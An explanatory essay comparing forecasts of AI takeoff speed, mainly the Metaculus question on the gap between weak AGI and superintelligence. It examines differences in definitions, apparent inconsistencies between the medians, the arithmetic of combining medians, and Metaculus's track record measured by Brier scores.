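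The group's view of takeoff has changed twice since that interview. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) accounted for the time needed to train new models with each improvement in software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Since they also expect the superhuman researcher during 2027, this implies a substantial chance that the two will arrive less than a year apart. The biggest influence was an estimate by METR, an AI evaluation group, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI.

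The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, whereas Metaculus forecasters predict what will actually happen. A government-imposed pause between weak AGI and superintelligence would therefore lengthen the Metaculus interval, but the project's figures exclude such a pause.

### From 20% of tasks to a doubling economy

Tom Davidson's measure starts earlier, when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and ends when it can do 100%. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expected this to take about three years. Including the final step to superintelligence makes the takeoff up to four years long, while counting only that step makes it less than one. Davidson's measure captures the period when AI is already disrupting work but can't yet do everything. But it is hard to decide when AI has reached 20%, because that requires a list of tasks and their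 economic value.

Paul Christiano's measure is whether the economy doubles in four years before it doubles in one. Economists could check this from ordinary statistics, without testing AI ability or deciding what counts as AGI. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about what happens *before* powerful AGI, because he expects weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. The gap question could miss much of that period.

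The drawback is that economic output may respond late to AI progress. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy with one part driven by AI and another by everything else. While the AI part is small, even rapid growth in it barely changes the total. By the time it is large enough to matter, it may be growing so fast that the whole economy soon doubles in a year. AI would have improved gradually, but the economic statistics would show a fast takeoff.

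Christiano now expects much faster change. In November he said AI could take over within six to twelve months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). World output is not close to doubling in four years, so an economic explosion that soon would be a fast takeoff by his measure.

The table compares the central estimates. All are medians except Davidson's, which are point predictions.

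| Forecast | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Four tests for weak AGI | Any human task | 28.1 months |
| Alexander, June 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Beyond top geniuses in 90% of fields | 4 years |
| Alexander, June 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | A century of technology in a year | 10 years |
| Lifland, interview published August 2026 | Automated coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 1.25 years |
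| Lifland, interview published August 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 2 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% of cognitive tasks | About 3 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | 100% of cognitive tasks | Significantly superhuman AI | Under 1 year |

The clearest evidence that definitions matter is that Alexander's median rises from four years to ten when only the end event changes. The words "slow" and "fast" also depend on the scale. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days and moderate if it lasts months or years. On that scale, both 28.1 months and the six-month takeoff that Manifold would call fast are moderate.

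Definitions probably don't explain all of the differences between forecasters. Alexander's starting point, AI doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs, sounds harder to reach than Metaculus's four short tests, and his endpoint covers 90% of fields instead of every human task. His four-year interval should therefore be shorter than Metaculus's, but it is 20 months longer. Some of this is because Alexander requires AI to surpass the best humans, not just match them. The rest may be disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

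## Do the published forecasts fit together?

Metaculus users forecast weak AGI, strong AGI and the gap on separate pages, so they can contradict themselves without noticing. At first sight, the 28-month median is incompatible with the dates they give for the other milestones, though the two should be compatible if the median reflects careful thought about takeoff.

### Superintelligence before strong AGI

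In *Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent*, a LessWrong user compared the gap question's forecast with the forecast dates for weak and strong AGI. At the time, the median dates were 14 April 2026 for weak AGI and 26 January 2031 for strong AGI, about 57 months apart, but the gap question's median was only 25.82 months. The user believed both numbers described the same interval because they took the gap question's end event to be the strong AI of the strong-AGI question.

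That was almost certainly a misreading, because the gap question's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention the strong-AGI tests. But correcting it makes the puzzle worse. People can assemble a model car, answer exam questions, solve programming problems and convince a judge that they are human. An AI that matches the best humans at everything could therefore pass the strong-AGI tests, or learn to pass them within a week. Superintelligence should arrive no earlier than strong AGI, so the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence should be at least as long as the gap between weak and strong AGI.

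Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum had noticed a larger mismatch when the median forecast for strong AGI was 2038. The forecasts put weak and strong AGI 11 years apart, but superintelligence about ten months after the first AGI. Someone replied that people had already pointed out this inconsistency at least twice. It is less serious if the ten months came from the oracle question, as seems likely, because an oracle doesn't have to build a model car, as a strong AGI does.

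The mismatch had shrunk by July 2026 but was still there. The table's last column adds the gap median to the weak-AGI median to give a rough date for superintelligence.

| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Months apart | Gap median | Weak AGI plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong post | April 2026 | January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 | June 2028 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 | July 2030 |
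| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 | January 2030 |

By this sum, superintelligence arrives before strong AGI every time, by almost three years in October 2025, according to the figures on Anthony's question page, and by ten months in July 2026. The mismatch shrank because forecasters moved their strong-AGI forecast 31 months earlier, from June 2033 to Metaculus's July median of 8 November 2030. The median forecast for the gap fell by less than five months over the same period.

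The criteria could explain some of this. Strong AGI requires a single unified system and a public announcement, whereas a superintelligence may rely on specialist sub-agents and doesn't have to be announced. The media's role probably matters more. A forecaster might expect journalists to declare superintelligence once AI surpasses humans at intellectual work, regardless of the definition's requirements for football and cooking, and so could reasonably expect superintelligence before a robot that can assemble the car.

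### Medians don't add or subtract

One of the replies to the LessWrong post was that the subtraction itself is invalid. Even if the same people answered all three questions, and each of them was perfectly consistent, the median interval wouldn't have to equal the difference between the median dates. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely, with dates in months from now:

| | Weak AGI | Strong AGI | Interval |
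|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Future B | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Future C | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| **Median** | **20** | **60** | **10** |

The median dates are 40 months apart, but the median interval is 10 months. The median dates are month 20, from future B, and month 60, from future C, so subtracting them combines dates from different futures.

Effects of this size occur in real forecasts. For the two milestones Eli Lifland compared, the median interval was about 40% of the difference between the median dates. The LessWrong user's 25.82 months is 45% of 57 months, so the shape of the distributions might account for most of that mismatch. The mismatch between ten months and 11 years would be much harder to explain this way.

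Adding medians is no safer. As an illustration, take the quartiles from July 2026 and treat them as three equally likely values. Counting from 26 July, the wait for weak AGI is then 2, 13 or 39 months, and the gap is 8, 28 or 117 months. If the wait and the gap are independent, there are nine equally likely totals:

10, 21, 30, 41, **47**, 67, 119, 130, 156

Adding the two medians gives 41 months, but the median of the total is 47. Using 47 months moves the forecast date for superintelligence from January to June 2030. Strong AGI was forecast to be about 51 months away, so the mismatch shrinks from about ten months to about four.

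The result depends on how the wait and the gap are correlated. If the shortest wait is paired with the shortest gap and the longest with the longest, the median total is 41 months. Other pairings of the same six numbers give medians from 30 to 67 months. At 67 months, superintelligence would arrive in February 2032, well after strong AGI.

It's unclear whether forecasters expect the wait for weak AGI and the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence to be positively or negatively correlated. Fast progress would shorten both. But if an awkward condition such as the Atari game delays weak AGI, AI will be more advanced when the gap begins, so a long wait would go with a short gap.

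The example shows that the July medians don't prove a contradiction, although three values only crudely approximate a whole probability curve, and the true median total could differ from all those in the example. The gap question provides only a duration, but a fair test would need a median *date* for superintelligence. If superintelligence never comes before strong AGI, a consistent forecaster's median date for superintelligence can't be earlier than their median date for strong AGI.

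### A contradiction that arithmetic can't explain

The oracle question also measures time from weak AGI, so its forecast is directly comparable to the one for superintelligent AI. An oracle only has to answer questions, so it should arrive no later than superintelligent AI, and the median and quartiles of its forecast should be no higher.

In late October 2025, the medians on the page for casens's question were in the right order, but the upper quartiles were reversed, at 159 months for the oracle and 135 for superintelligence. Forecasters thus gave the oracle a 25% chance of taking more than 159 months, and superintelligence a smaller chance of taking that long.

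Both forecasts can be right only if the oracle question is harder to satisfy in some way, for instance because it requires deeper knowledge than any human has. Otherwise the two groups of forecasters disagree about the slow scenarios. The upper quartiles were in the right order in late 2024, so the mismatch may be a temporary result of having few forecasters. It still makes the upper end of the gap forecast, which covers slow takeoffs, hard to trust.

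### Different forecasters and old forecasts

Another commenter under the LessWrong post suggested that different people were answering the different questions, and that some didn't know about the other questions. This is plausible, because in July 2026 the gap question had only about a fifth as many forecasters as either of the AGI questions. At least about four-fifths of the people who forecast weak AGI therefore didn't forecast the gap. Those who did may be unusually interested in takeoff, and perhaps more inclined to expect a fast one.

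Inconsistencies can also last a long time on Metaculus, because a user who spots one can only add one more forecast to hundreds of others. In a prediction market, a trader could profit from the inconsistency by betting on both questions, and the bets would make the prices more consistent.

In a separate forum thread, one user defended the site's forecasters while admitting that its AGI questions are full of contradictions. The user blamed a lack of time, since almost everyone is an unpaid volunteer with thousands of questions to keep up to date. Only 601 people had earned more than 1,000 points then, and one person had reached exactly 1,000 by forecasting on six questions.

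The LessWrong commenter who suggested that the questions attract different people also pointed out that forecasters forget to update their predictions. This probably affects the AGI dates more than the gap, because a forecast of "28 months after weak AGI" doesn't go out of date as time passes. In July 2026, the weak-AGI forecast had a quarter of its probability before 23 September, less than two months away. Some of that probability may have come from forecasts that nobody had revised. But the question can resolve to a past date, so some forecasters may have thought that an existing system already qualified.

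The strong-AGI median has also been unstable. It was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 that September, and later March 2038. A ten-month mismatch is small compared with a seven-year jump in about two months, and it could easily appear or vanish without anyone changing their mind about takeoff.

### What the track record can show

A good record on similar questions would be a reason to trust the gap forecast despite these problems. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

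Vasco Grilo compiled scores for the community prediction at different times before questions resolved, in connection with Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023):

| Time before resolution | All questions | Number | AI questions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.092 | 1,710 | 0.198 | 46 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 777 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 334 | 0.254 | 13 |
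| 3 years | 0.133 | 57 | 0.292 | 1 |
| 5 years | 0.278 | 8 | – | – |

Five years ahead, the community's forecasts did worse than always answering 50%, but there were only eight questions, far too few to support a conclusion. Its scores on AI questions were poor even one year ahead, though there were only 13 of them. A second Metaculus formula, which gave more weight to users with good records, scored 0.107 on AI questions a year ahead, so those users seem to have known more than the community prediction reflected.

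Three Metaculus staff members, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, disputed the claim that the site's AI forecasts were close to chance. They counted 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the community scored 0.207. In their simulation, bad luck alone gave a perfectly calibrated crowd (one whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and so on) a worse score nearly a quarter of the time.

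Their results for numeric questions are more relevant, because the gap question is numeric. They scored these forecasts by averaging the Brier scores of every statement of the form "the answer will be at most *x*". Over 88 AI questions, the community scored 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly across the allowed range would have scored 0.172. The formula that favoured users with good records did no better here, at 0.103. Mühlbacher added that the community had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst.

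This is decent evidence that Metaculus users know something about AI. But the staff warned that a good overall record doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question, and the record may leave out some awkward cases. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* mentions a question writer who promised to resolve up to 40 overdue AI questions within weeks but hadn't done so eighteen months later.

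Evidence about longer periods is scarce. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* relies mainly on another site, PredictionBook, partly because Metaculus had few resolved questions that had run for more than five years. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a search of older forecasting exercises that found little of value. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, and few included probabilities. The gap question has probabilities, but its end event is so vague that the forecast could be just as hard to judge.

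In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the 11-year mismatch, one participant argued that nobody has ever shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, least of all for an unprecedented event. Another replied that careful reasoning still helps, and that some people had anticipated the previous five years of AI progress much better than most. Their success suggests that AI progress is partly predictable, but it doesn't show that the Metaculus crowd can predict the time from weak AGI to superintelligence.

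### Bad criteria or a careless crowd?

The faults in the criteria and in the crowd need different remedies. A clearer definition of superintelligence wouldn't bring more people to the gap question or make them update their forecasts, and forecasters would still have to guess how journalists will interpret "any task" even if the crowd were larger and more attentive.

Metaculus could find the cause of the odd order by asking the same people for all three dates together. Each person would describe several possible futures and give dates for weak AGI, strong AGI and superintelligence in each. If hardly anyone put superintelligence first, the mismatch would come from combining different crowds or from the arithmetic of medians. If many did, Metaculus could tell from their explanations whether they were relying on a loophole in the definitions or had not read them.

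AI forecasters could make this much easier. They now match or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026), and they could revise hundreds of related forecasts at once. But researchers don't yet know how well that success carries over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones, which are about what will happen if something else happens first. The gap question is close to conditional, since it is about the months after an event that may still be years away.
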